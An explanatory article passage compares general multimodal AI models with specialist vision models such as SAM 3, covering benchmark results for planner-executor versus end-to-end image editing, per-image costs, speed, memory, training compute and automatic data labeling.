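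Tools looked much cheaper, raising the cost of counting and of reading text by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.20. But this increase was measured from a very high level of reasoning, while the other ratio started from the lowest. If a request cost 1 cent at low effort and 10 cents at the very high setting, tools might bring the total to between 10.4 and 12 cents. It is unclear how much they would add at low effort.

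Specialist models can also serve as tools. Rasheed and colleagues report that a dedicated model substantially improved the localization of small targets in satellite images, one of Astra's weakest tasks. Using a specialist is sensible here because more reasoning doesn't correct the error, but somebody still has to build and maintain the specialist.

### One model or a planner and an executor?

Dividing a task between models has its own disadvantage, because one model has to pass instructions to the other. Wu and colleagues measured this disadvantage with their split-by-task model, using image editing requests that need some reasoning. For example, a user might ask to see the hydrant after a night of heavy snow, without saying what should change in the picture.

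They started from one trained model and made three versions of it with the same editing examples:

- The end-to-end model reasons about the request, writes an explicit instruction and draws the new picture.
- The planner does the reasoning but stops after writing the instruction.
- The executor receives the original picture, the request and the instruction, and draws the new picture.

The planner and executor together do the same job as the end-to-end model. The table compares them on two benchmarks, RISEBench and KRIS-Bench.

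| Test | Planner and executor | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| RISEBench, changes over time | 18.82 | 22.35 |
| RISEBench, cause and effect | 22.22 | 27.77 |
| RISEBench, spatial | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| RISEBench, logical | 11.76 | 9.41 |
| RISEBench, overall | 16.66 | 18.88 |
| KRIS-Bench, factual | 61.40 | 64.73 |
| KRIS-Bench, conceptual | 71.17 | 72.32 |
| KRIS-Bench, procedural | 64.58 | 66.16 |
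| KRIS-Bench, overall | 66.48 | 68.33 |

The end-to-end model did better overall on both, likely in part because it could still use its full reasoning while drawing, whereas the executor received only the final instruction.

The margins on RISEBench are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 360 edits, of which the end-to-end model got 68 right and the pair got 60. On logical edits, where the pair led, that would mean 10 right answers against 8, a difference that could easily be chance. The end-to-end model's lead in all three groups of KRIS-Bench is better evidence in its favor. Both systems failed more than four-fifths of the RISEBench edits, so neither would be reliable enough for this kind of work.

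Because the parts were equally good, the test isolates the effect of dividing the work. In practice, developers who combine models can choose the best one for each part. Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-Image-1 beat every unified model at drawing the answers to problems in *RealUnify*, even though Gemini could pass information to GPT-Image-1 only in words. A much stronger separate model easily outweighs a small advantage from integration.

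### Speed, memory and price

The price of a general model is easiest to see when it has to answer the same question about many images. In tests of reading text in images, Roboflow's *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 87.2 percent at $0.016 per sample with low reasoning effort, and 91.2 percent at $0.021 with high effort. At these prices, a million images would cost $16,000 to $21,000.

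At 30 milliseconds per image, SAM 3 could process a million images in about 8.3 hours on one H200. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that would cost about $33. Finding objects and reading text are different tasks, and the estimate excludes the time spent loading images and allows only one phrase per image. However, these limitations are unlikely to explain a difference of several hundred times.

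Most of that advantage disappears when the specialist needs a language model to direct it. In Di and colleagues' tests, SAM 3 and Qwen3-VL together took about 29 seconds per image. Carion and colleagues found that a language model could take as many as 60 steps on a difficult request, so the time needed for a single answer is also hard to predict.

A general model can save memory by replacing many specialists. At two bytes per parameter, SAM 3's weights take up about 1.7 GB and BAGEL's take up 28 GB, as much as about 16 specialists of SAM 3's size. Someone who needs only three or four tasks would therefore save memory by using specialists, but a service that has to accept any request couldn't store a separate model for each.

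Specialist models can also require a lot of compute. SAM 3 tracks every object in a video separately, so the compute it needs grows with the number of objects. Running at 30 frames per second took two H200 GPUs for 10 objects and eight for 64. A later version processes objects in groups of 16, which made it 5.2 times faster with 128 objects.

Specialist models can also take a lot of compute to train, despite their narrow tasks. SAM 3 took 172,000 A100 GPU-hours and another 86,000 H200 GPU-hours. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* that VILA-U, a 7-billion-parameter model that understands and generates images, took about 20,000 A100 GPU-hours. The comparison is loose because VILA-U builds on an existing language model and does different work.

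Generality can rule out shortcuts that would be safe for one task. Chen and colleagues measured attention in VILA-U during question answering and image generation. In question answering, image tokens received about 30 percent of the attention in the first layer and less than 10 percent in the middle and late layers. In image generation, they typically received 30 to 60 percent in both early and late layers.

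A model that only answers questions can stop updating most of its image tokens in the attention and feed-forward layers, while its text tokens still use the image. In a smaller version of VILA-U trained only for understanding, this cut computation by 76 percent and lowered accuracy on GQA, a question-answering test, from 52.9 to 49.9.

The same shortcut would break image generation, because each new image token has to go through the network to predict the next. Chen and colleagues designed a different shortcut for that task. But when they trained the model on both tasks, each with its own shortcut, training on one task no longer improved the other, which had been much of the reason for training them together. The two shortcuts had led the tasks to rely on different weights.

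Some ways of speeding up a unified model after training work for both understanding and generation. Zhan and colleagues trained a small scoring network to decide which tokens in Show-o2 and BAGEL still need processing. Both tasks share one part of the network, and extra parts adjust the scores as an image is generated. The scores also help decide when to skip layers and when to stop refining an image. The full method made understanding up to 1.93 times faster while keeping 98.03 percent of the original performance. That is useful, but much too small to make up the speed difference between a large general model and a small specialist.

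### Which model for which job?

A specialist model is usually the better choice for a fixed task on many images. A factory that checks every bottle for the same defect needs quick results, an adjustable threshold and a cost per image close to zero. Specialist models are also the safer choice for measuring distances, restoring images that people will rely on, and classifying cells.

General systems suit requests that are varied, unusual or infrequent. At Astra's measured price, processing a thousand images would cost about $16, less than paying people to label a training set. General systems are also the natural choice when the hard part is working out what the user means, provided a slightly inaccurate box or mask would do no harm.

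Combining the two makes sense when a request needs both reasoning and precise output, as with the Mario banner. An end-to-end unified model is more attractive when the reasoning is hard to put into a short instruction, or when text and pictures have to alternate many times. Wu and colleagues' results support using a unified model for editing, unless a developer can get much better results by combining stronger separate models.

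A general model can also help build a specialist that then runs without it. To label SAM 3's training data, Carion and colleagues used fine-tuned Llama models to check masks and look for missed objects, and people corrected the remaining errors. On a set of food and drink images, this reduced the human time per image-phrase pair from 50 seconds to 23.

They then tried removing people from the labeling process. They trained a version of SAM 3 without food and drink data, had it label new images in that category, and let the language models reject the bad labels. With enough of these images, plus high-quality data from other categories, a model trained on the automatic labels did about as well as one trained on labels that people had checked and corrected. Training on the automatic labels alone gave worse results.
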